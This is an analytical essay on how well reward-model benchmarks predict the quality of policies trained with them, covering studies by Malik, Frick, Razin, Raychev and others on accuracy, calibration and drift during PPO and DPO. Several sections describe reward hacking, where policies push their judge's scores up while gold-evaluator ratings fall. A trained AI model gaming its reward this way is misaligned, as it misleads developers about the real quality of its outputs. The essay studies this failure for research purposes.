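In all of these tests, one reward model judges another. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used human judges instead in *It Takes Two*. They built ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from Llama 2 7B, using questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. The best policy and the fifth best each answered 1,000 questions. Annotators with computer science expertise and access to search engines then chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it. The best reward model disagreed with them on about 40% of the pairs, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 35%.

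That 40% is an error rate, and the loss of accuracy is much smaller. An appendix gives the agreement with people as 60.5%, and the reward model's accuracy on the Stack Exchange preference benchmark appears to be 66.1%. (The table's column headings seem to be swapped, because 66.1 is listed as the policy's performance and the policy's grades only go up to 10.) If 66.1% is the right figure, the reward model was mediocre on both sets, and its accuracy fell by less than six points. The agreement rate comes from 1,000 pairs, so its margin of sampling error is about three points.

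The two figures also use different labels. The benchmark uses preferences recorded in the Stack Exchange data, while the annotators made new judgements, so part of the drop could come from the change in who judged the answers. Some disagreement with people is unavoidable because even two annotators would not always agree. Each pair also contains answers from two policies of unequal quality, which should make the better answer easier to pick than in training, where a single policy writes both.

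When Lu and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter base model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the apparent benchmark accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.6%, but agreement with people stayed at about 60%. The benchmark gain was only 1.5 points, so this result is not strong evidence that benchmark improvements fail to carry over.

The disagreements seemed to affect training. When the researchers removed the questions on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed and trained the policy again, it improved significantly in the statistical sense. Since this filter needs human labels, they also devised an automatic score called SEAM. It measures how much the reward model overrates responses known to be worse than a reference answer, giving more weight to responses the policy is more likely to write. Dropping the 20% of questions with the worst SEAM scores improved the trained policy, while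 dropping a random 20% made no significant difference.

Lu and colleagues tried three sources of worse responses: GPT-4, answers to similar questions, and adversarial attacks that alter words until the reward model makes a mistake. The filter worked best with GPT-4's responses and worst with the adversarial ones. The attacks reliably caused reward model errors, but on garbled text that the policy would almost never write. This fits the view that a reward model's errors matter for training mainly when they occur on responses the policy is likely to write.

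### Changing the prompt or changing the response

An older experiment tested the effects of unfamiliar responses and unfamiliar prompts separately. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a public reward model on an English dataset in which each prompt is a text to summarise and people had marked the better of two summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

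| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures whether a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. The confidence for a pair is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the response with the higher score. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ pairs:

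$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\big|.$$

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2. One probable reason for the difference is that both responses in a pair share a prompt. If an unfamiliar prompt shifts both scores by a similar amount, their order rarely changes.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses, with increasing probability. With moderate changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. If the same holds for a policy's responses, the risky ones are those that differ only somewhat from the training data, because the reward model's confidence doesn't fall enough to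 reflect its loss of accuracy.

Neither test sampled responses from another model, though, and both depend on the original human labels staying correct after the text changes. Translation can introduce a mistake into the better summary, and LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may no longer hold once many words are random. Some of the measured errors may therefore be errors in the labels. The experiment also covers only one reward model, which is much older than those in the Pythia study. It supports the claim that responses matter more than prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on a policy's responses.

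### A lean towards the reward model's own base model

Reward models also differ in how they score responses from particular models. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They converted the scores for each prompt into ranks from first to eighth because reward models use different scales.

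The researchers then compared how different groups of reward models ranked the same responses. This controls for quality, since a model that writes better responses should rank higher with every group. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than the other groups did, and the Llama-based and Qwen-based groups also ranked responses from their own families higher. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data. Training data had a separate effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses from Tulu, ranked Tulu's responses higher still.

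The 977 prompts had no labelled right answers, so the test can't show whether this lean reduces accuracy. The lean is unlikely to explain the losses that Razin and colleagues measured, because each pair of policy responses came from a single policy.

### Agreement with a gold reward model

The Pythia figures are for policies before reinforcement learning begins. In a toy task where each response was a point on a plane, Ackermann and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples during training and found that it fell quickly.

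The figures also depend on the gold reward model. The Pythia-1B reward model trained on UltraFeedback lost 19.3 points of accuracy when ArmoRM was the judge, but 13.8 points when GRM-Gemma-2-2B was. Razin and colleagues also tested GRM-Gemma-2-2B against ArmoRM, as one of four public reward models. The two agreed on 80.2% of UltraFeedback pairs, but on only 70% to 74% of the pairs from the six policies. So at least one of the two models that stood in for human judgement must be wrong on more than a quarter of the policies' pairs. People would have to label those pairs to show which one, but the human labels that Lu and colleagues collected are for pairs written by two different policies.

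## Does the highest-scoring reward model give the best policy?

The highest-scoring reward model does not reliably give the best policy. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. The three with the highest RewardBench 2 scores gave worse policies than eleven of the others. Yet those three were the best at picking good responses from the starting policy's own samples, so poor judgement of that policy's responses does not obviously explain the result.

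### Seventeen PPO runs

Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute had fine-tuned on example responses but not yet on preferences. The training prompts came from Tulu 3's own preference dataset. The reward models differed in their starting model, training data, learning rate and number of training passes. All of them used the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. This excluded Qwen-based reward models, so every reward model descends from the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

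Malik and colleagues then averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks, taking the best checkpoint from several settings. The starting policy averages 54.1, and a version of Tulu 3 trained directly on the same preference data with DPO averages 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data include Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
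| Tulu base, Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the top row span 19 points, but the scores of their policies span only 1.2. The best policy overall scored 60.7 and came from a reward model that scored 55.6, while the reward model that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Two of the nine reward models had the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points. Most of the spread among the nine policies could therefore be due to chance.

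The benchmark does identify bad reward models. Malik and colleagues created three by reversing preference labels. The one that scored 42.0 improved the policy by only about two points, the one that scored 21.9 left it unchanged, and the one that scored 6.1 made it much worse.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's score is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 without the three reward models with reversed labels. A team choosing from a leaderboard would never consider those three, so the negative figure describes its situation better.

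The Llama-based reward models account for most of that negative correlation. One of them was trained on the Tulu preferences with the same learning rate and number of passes as the matching pair mentioned above. It scored nine or ten points higher than that pair on the benchmark, but its policy scored three to four points lower. With the Tulu and Skywork preferences combined, two Llama-based reward models produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4 for the policy from a Tulu-based one with the same settings. So the highest-scoring reward model in the experiment, at 72.9, improved the policy by less than half a point. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker drift penalty, and the gap remained.

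The reward model does not need to start from exactly the same weights as the policy. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the finished Tulu 3 8B, which had already been through preference training and reinforcement learning.

The original RewardBench and RM-Bench have the same problem as RewardBench 2. On the original RewardBench, the three Llama-based reward models score 88.6 to 89.3, while the nine successful ones score 76.2 to 85.9. All three also score higher than all nine on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore style.

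### Unfamiliar prompts, or unfamiliar data?

The two reward models trained only on Skywork preferences produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the reward models not having been trained on the prompts that PPO used. The policy from the comparable Skywork-trained reward model scored one to two points lower than those from the matching pair of Tulu-trained reward models, a smaller loss than the one from changing the base model.

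However, the two datasets differ in more than their prompts. The Tulu preferences contain 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and some of the responses come from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. The Skywork set has 80,000 pairs collected from existing datasets. The shortfall could come from the smaller set, different labels, or the lack of responses from the policy. Adding the Skywork preferences to the Tulu preferences did no visible harm, so the shortfall seems to come more from the missing Tulu data than from the Skywork data.

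The domain scores suggest another reason why these two looked better on the benchmark than they were. Malik and colleagues give a breakdown for the best reward model trained on each dataset from the Tulu base:

| Training data | Average | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu preferences | 63.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork preferences | 66.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 |

The Skywork-trained reward model has the higher average because it is much better at spotting off-topic responses, but it is 11 points worse on factuality, the domain that best predicted best-of-16 results. A team that needs accurate answers could avoid choosing it by checking the domain scores instead of the average. Checking domain scores would not have revealed the problem with the Llama-based reward models, which also did well on factuality.

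### Best-of-16 gives a different answer

Malik and colleagues also had each of 113 reward models pick one of sixteen responses that Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote to each prompt. The prompts came from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning, chat and instruction following. The selected responses' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

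Some of that strength comes from the wide range of reward models, as in the PPO runs. But the two uses still differ when compared on the same reward models. Among the 14 reward models in the PPO experiment with normal labels, the benchmark's correlation is 0.66 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results.

Best-of-16 requires less of a reward model than training does. The candidates are all ordinary responses from an unchanged policy, and by the best-of-n formula, the selected responses have a KL of only 1.8 from that policy. Training can move the policy much further. Razin and colleagues also point out that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever the size of its scores, but can be a poor choice for policy gradient training if its scores lie too close together.

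The 0.87 also depends on the weak generator, which Malik and colleagues chose because stronger policies got too many responses right. If each of a policy's sixteen responses to a prompt had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all sixteen would be correct for 44% of prompts, and even a random choice would succeed on those prompts. Malik and colleagues saw signs of this in their trials, where reward models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others with the weak generator, but not with stronger ones.

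Choosing a weak generator was reasonable for comparing reward models, since a test that they all pass can't separate them. But the 0.87 therefore comes from a policy that makes many obvious mistakes. A stronger policy would need harder prompts to produce a useful mix of right and wrong responses, and its mistakes on those prompts might be harder to recognise. The experiment kept the same seven tests, so it doesn't show whether RewardBench 2 would predict selection results for a stronger policy on harder prompts. That case is more relevant to a laboratory whose policy writes better responses than most of those in the benchmark.

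### What the PPO runs can and cannot prove

In their PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues varied the reward models' base and training data but kept the benchmark's responses the same, so the results don't show whether responses from other models give misleading scores. To isolate the effect of the responses, they would have had to keep the reward models and the policy fixed, score the reward models on responses from several sources, and compare how well each set of scores predicted the outcome.

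The best-of-16 results come close to such a test, and they are evidence against the simple explanation. They measure how well each reward model chooses among the starting policy's own responses, and the three Llama-based reward models come first on this measure too. A benchmark made entirely of responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT might therefore have ranked the same three highest.

This argument has two weaknesses. The best-of-16 prompts were not the prompts used in PPO, and a reward model could do well on one set and badly on the other. The responses also changed during training. A Llama-based reward model might score the starting policy's responses accurately but give high scores to bad responses that the policy produces later. A mismatch of responses would still be the cause, but a test on the starting policy could not detect it.

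Slow learning would produce a similar result. If the Llama-based reward models gave the policy's responses nearly equal scores, the policy would have little to learn from. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so the final averages can't distinguish a policy that barely changed from one that improved slightly before reward hacking made it worse.

The rule that a reward model should share the policy's lineage is also less general than these runs suggest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained OLMo-2-1B-SFT, a small model from the Allen Institute, with 13 public reward models built on Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and InternLM models. All 13 improved the policy, as measured by the gold reward model, even though none was built on OLMo. A shared lineage is therefore not necessary for improvement, although an OLMo-based reward model might have done better.

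The preference data also affects the trained policy, even when the reward models share a base model. Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base of every reward model in their Qwen3 experiment, so the differences they found between trained policies must come from the preference data. A team that follows the lineage rule still has to choose which responses to train its reward model on.

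The PPO runs show that no single ranking of reward models suits every training setup. Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the data and training method behind a high-scoring reward model and apply them to their own base model. This takes more work than downloading the top model on a leaderboard. The advice is also only partly tested, since their experiment used a single starting policy.

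### People judge the trained policies

The outcomes described so far all come from automatic tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to compare the trained policies and used the results to check a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

One part of PPE consists of 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 chatbots. The labels are votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better response. The other part tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from one model, and automatic checks determine which are correct. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

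The correctness half resembles training more closely than RewardBench does, because the reward model has to compare many attempts by the same model, with mistakes that the model made naturally. But the responses still come from four models other than the policy that a team wants to train.

To see which scores predict real results, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models, most of them near the top of RewardBench, and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used the response the reward model scored highest as the preferred response and one from a randomly chosen rank as the rejected response. They trained the copies on these pairs with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes on the copies and three unmodified Llama models.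 The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got a rating of 1178, and the table shows how far each copy scored above or below it. Each rating has a margin of error of about ten points.

| Reward model used for training | Change in Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | +38 |
| Athene 8B | +31 |
| InternLM2 7B | +26 |
| OffsetBias 8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM 8B | +11 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −2 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −5 |
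| InternLM2 20B | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | −6 |

Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. They include the largest, with 340 billion parameters, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, whose 7-billion-parameter version came third. The differences are modest in practice. The best copy leads the worst by 44 points, which means that users would prefer it about 56% of the time.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already scored well, so the correlation shows only that differences among high scores did not help predict the results, possibly because developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark. It doesn't show whether RewardBench can tell good reward models from bad ones. Malik and colleagues later found a hint of such tuning. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely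 for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which they had not tuned to either benchmark.

PPE did better, with accuracy on its human votes correlating with the Arena results at 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with those results. In training, a single policy writes all the responses, so knowing that one chatbot usually beats another is of little help. Judging individual pairs correctly is closer to the task. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted its results better than its average score did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

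The 0.77 correlation calls for some caution. With only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and prompt categories, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true one. Chatbot Arena supplied the benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the votes on the trained policies, so some of the agreement may reflect the tastes of that site's users.

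The training method also matters. In this experiment, each reward model ranked the starting policy's responses once, and the policy then learned from those fixed pairs, so it could not find new responses and have them scored. This makes the experiment more like best-of-16 than like PPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may have different requirements. The results from Malik and colleagues support this. On PPE's correctness half, the three Llama-based reward models that did badly in PPO scored higher (63.7 to 64.6) than the nine successful ones (57.5 to 61.6). On the human votes, the two groups overlap at the top. A team relying on PPE would therefore not have known to avoid the Llama-based reward models either.

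### The best reward model changes with the policy

Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with the four public reward models whose accuracy they had measured. They used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, repeated each combination three times, and judged the results by ArmoRM's scores. The reward model that produced the largest improvement differed between policies, so no single ranking of the four could have been right for all of them, however carefully its makers chose the test responses.

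Razin and colleagues found that the most accurate reward model was not always the most effective, whether they measured accuracy on UltraFeedback responses or on the policy's own. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four reward models, had the widest spread of scores. Training with it raised the reward it assigned the most for every policy, but the gold reward did not rise to match. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, different starting policies need different reward models.

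A larger experiment in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used 13 public reward models to train each of four small policies, again on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The researchers also measured each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties domain and using ArmoRM's preferences as the labels. The table shows how much the results varied across five of the 13 reward models. Its last three columns give the average rise in gold reward over three runs.

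| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | OLMo 2 1B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 74% | 0.268 | 0.348 | 0.212 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | about 70% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 47% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 39% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 |

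Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B gave the best result for OLMo but a very poor one (−1.945) for the smaller Llama policy. The three runs behind the poor result were similar, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain it. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for both Llama policies but only eleventh for OLMo. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the 13 but came second or third for each of the three policies.

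The Skywork reward model in the second row leads the published RewardBench 2 results, but it came eleventh or twelfth for each of these three policies. The reward model in the first row, from Malik and colleagues' own project, had the highest accuracy under ArmoRM's labels. It came last for OLMo and second to last for the smaller Llama policy, even though it is built on a Llama model.

Disagreement about what counts as a good response can't fully explain these reversals, because ArmoRM supplied both the benchmark labels and the final judgement. The prompts and responses did differ between the benchmark and training. The runs were also short, with only two passes over the prompts and a very low learning rate, so they mostly compare how quickly each reward model improves a policy. A longer run might favour a more accurate reward model that is slower at first.

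### Equal scores, opposite results

Two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can have very different effects on the policy they train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement of two responses before choosing one. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9 and 88.5 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2. The researchers then used each to train Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

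The reward models' written judgements may explain this. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct choice, then check whether the reward model had given the same essential reasons. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B's reasons failed this check in 36.7% of the cases where it chose correctly, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might rightly prefer a sympathetic response to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic response has bullet points. A benchmark would count that choice as correct, but a policy trained with that reward model would learn to add bullet points.

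Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which also requires the right reasons, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Both results come from only seven reward models and depend heavily on the collapsed run, which used RRM-32B. Without that run, the correlation for ordinary accuracy rises to 0.81 on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and 0.66 on RewardBench 2, while the stricter score's is 0.90 on HelpSteer3. Accuracy therefore tracked moderate differences fairly well but did not predict the collapse. Two of the six remaining reward models had been trained to improve the stricter score, so its success needs confirming on reward models from other developers.

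### A benchmark that reports agreement

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. The benchmark covers 2,830 questions from people with known individual needs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that met the person's needs and one that avoided meeting them. Human raters confirmed that both responses were generally good, so they differ mainly in whether they suit that person.

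To compare benchmark scores with policy results, Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. A larger Qwen model judged the policy's responses to the benchmark's own questions. This setup favours the benchmark because the test of the policy uses the same prompts and standard of quality. However, the benchmark's responses come from a much stronger model than the policy.

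| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also produced the best policy. But InternLM2-1.8B, which scored barely better than guessing on the benchmark, produced a policy almost as good. Two of the other reward models left the policy below its starting average of about 0.136. A team that picked a reward model from the middle of the table would have done much worse than one that picked the lowest scorer.

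The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the results they produce is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. With only six reward models, a random order would match the PPO results at least this well about a quarter of the time. The two rival benchmarks had lower correlations for PPO, 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to establish that difference.

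The claim of strong agreement rests mainly on another measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. The benchmark scores 0.93 for PPO, where 1 is perfect. But with six reward models and the weights that Ma and colleagues use, any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The 0.93 is therefore little evidence of agreement beyond InternLM2-7B coming first in both lists.

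Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy comes from hundreds of questions and has a narrow margin of error. This makes the benchmark scores precise, but adding more questions would not reduce the uncertainty about whether those scores predict training results. That uncertainty comes from having only six reward models and one policy.

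## Does a reward model stay reliable as training changes the policy?

Whether a reward model stays reliable seems to depend on the task and the length of the run. In one creative-writing run, the policy's rating from its own judge kept rising while its rating from a gold evaluator fell by 300 points. In a mathematics run, a reward model's average score stayed within 0.06 of the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The details of these experiments suggest possible causes, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one.

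### Judging stories from a moving policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained language models (the policies) to write short stories, with other language models as judges. A judge reads a prompt and two stories and names the better one. Direct-answer judges give only a verdict, while reasoning judges write out their reasoning before giving one. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion.

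Stories have no correct answer to check against, so the researchers built a gold evaluator by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on the gold evaluator's verdicts for about 22,000 pairs. On 1,000 held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the direct-answer judges did at every model size.

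The policies learned by online DPO. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt at every step, and the judge picks one. For a chosen story $y^+$ and a rejected story $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right).$$

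At the start of training, the loss is 0.69 for every pair. With $\beta = 0.02$, it drops to 0.31 once the chosen story's log-probability has risen by 50 more than the rejected story's. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out. The judge therefore affects both which pairs the policy learns from and how they are labelled.

Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories from the policy, and the gold evaluator compared stories from different snapshots and policies. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which

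$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

The table shows the lead of the best snapshot trained with a direct-answer judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size. A lead of 126 points means winning about 67% of comparisons.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
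| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate direct-answer judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Averaging each run's five best snapshots to reduce the influence of one lucky snapshot gives the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points.

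The researchers also saved one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training. Its accuracy on the fixed story pairs rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, but training with the 79.2% checkpoint produced a better policy than training with the final one. This comparison is better controlled because both checkpoints had the same format and training method, but it covers only one series of judge checkpoints.

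Accuracy on human stories still had some value. Before judge training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right on only 60% of pairs, and a policy trained with it peaked at 542 points. Judge training raised its accuracy to 83%, and a policy trained with the improved judge peaked at 803 points.

That advantage did not last. Between steps 320 and 460, the trained judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, the policy trained with the untrained judge was slightly ahead, although it had been behind ten steps earlier. Across the eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with direct-answer judges.

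Larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. The two policies smaller than these were still near their best when the run ended. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but Raychev and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Holding the policy close to its starting point did not help in this experiment. With a direct-answer judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, which let the policy move further from that point, raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Over the range tested, the policy with the lower $\beta$ gained more from the judge's correct verdicts than it lost from the wrong ones, at least as measured by the gold evaluator.

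### How far to trust the gold evaluator

The direct-answer judges were trained to imitate the gold evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for correct verdicts. Any difference between the policies could come from the training method, the response format or both, so the experiment does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training.

A more serious doubt concerns the gold evaluator, a direct-answer Qwen3 model that the researchers had tested only on stories by people. On a trained policy's stories, it may make some of the same mistakes as the direct-answer judges. Its ratings were also high despite obvious defects in the policy's output. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct-answer run's best snapshot had the same opening line. The evaluator can't detect this repetition across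 prompts because it is given only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt.

As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best snapshots in two of the settings. It chose the direct-answer policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), which the researchers call inconclusive. This result also conflicts with the size of the gold evaluator's Elo leads in those settings, 135 and 269, which correspond to win rates of about 68% and 82%. The larger model chose the direct-answer policy's story in 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second, and the upper ends of the two intervals are only 58% and 76%. Because this judge is another direct-answer Qwen3 model with its own instructions, its choices do not establish which policy people would prefer.

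The intervals in the table are also too narrow to support a general claim. They come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Ratings could also change a lot within a run. The policy trained with the untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 points in ten steps, an increase as large as the average gap between the two kinds of judge.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for judges built on Qwen3-1.7B. When policies were trained with judges that did not reason, their scores from those judges kept rising, but their scores from the gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fell very low. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and declined less. The gold judge is also a reasoning model, so in both studies the judges that produced the better-scoring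 policies had the same format as the gold judge. This fits Raychev and colleagues' suspicion about their own result, that the gold evaluator favours policies trained by judges with similar preferences. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

Whichever format is better, both found that policies trained with reasoning judges eventually got worse by the gold judge's standard while their own judge's scores stayed high or rose. Neither measured how often a judge was right about the policy's responses as the policy changed. The surviving records from the story experiment do not match verdicts to individual stories, so Raychev and colleagues could not calculate that accuracy.

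### Alike in selection, different in training

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared reward models that differ in how they treat disagreement between annotators. Their first type uses the Bradley-Terry formula and learns from the share of annotators who preferred each response. A second type uses the same formula but learns only the majority verdict, so a narrow majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The third, a Gaussian reward model, gives each response a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts preferences by

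$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sqrt{s(x,y_1)^2+s(x,y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Reward models of three types were used for best-of-n and PPO with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the results. The three types performed similarly in best-of-n. Under PPO, the majority-vote and Gaussian reward models quickly led to reward hacking, and the policies' gold scores fell.

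The majority-vote and Gaussian reward models scored 75.9% and 73.2% on RewardBench, both higher than the 71.7% of the model trained on annotator shares, which stayed more reliable as training changed the policy. Checking calibration would have revealed a problem only with the majority-vote model. On the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, its Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every pair. The Gaussian model scored 0.242, close to the 0.236 of the model trained on annotator shares.

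Under the Gaussian formula, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so preference data alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards. Fang and colleagues corrected this by also labelling individual responses as low, middling or high quality. The resulting reward models scored 78% to 82% on RewardBench and remained stable under PPO. But the labels came from a strong public reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, so the improvement may come as much from the extra information about quality as from the fixed scale.

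This experiment adds to the evidence from Malik and colleagues' PPO runs that success in best-of-n sampling does not guarantee success in training. It compares reward models on one small policy and uses another reward model in place of human judgment.

### A reward model that kept its calibration

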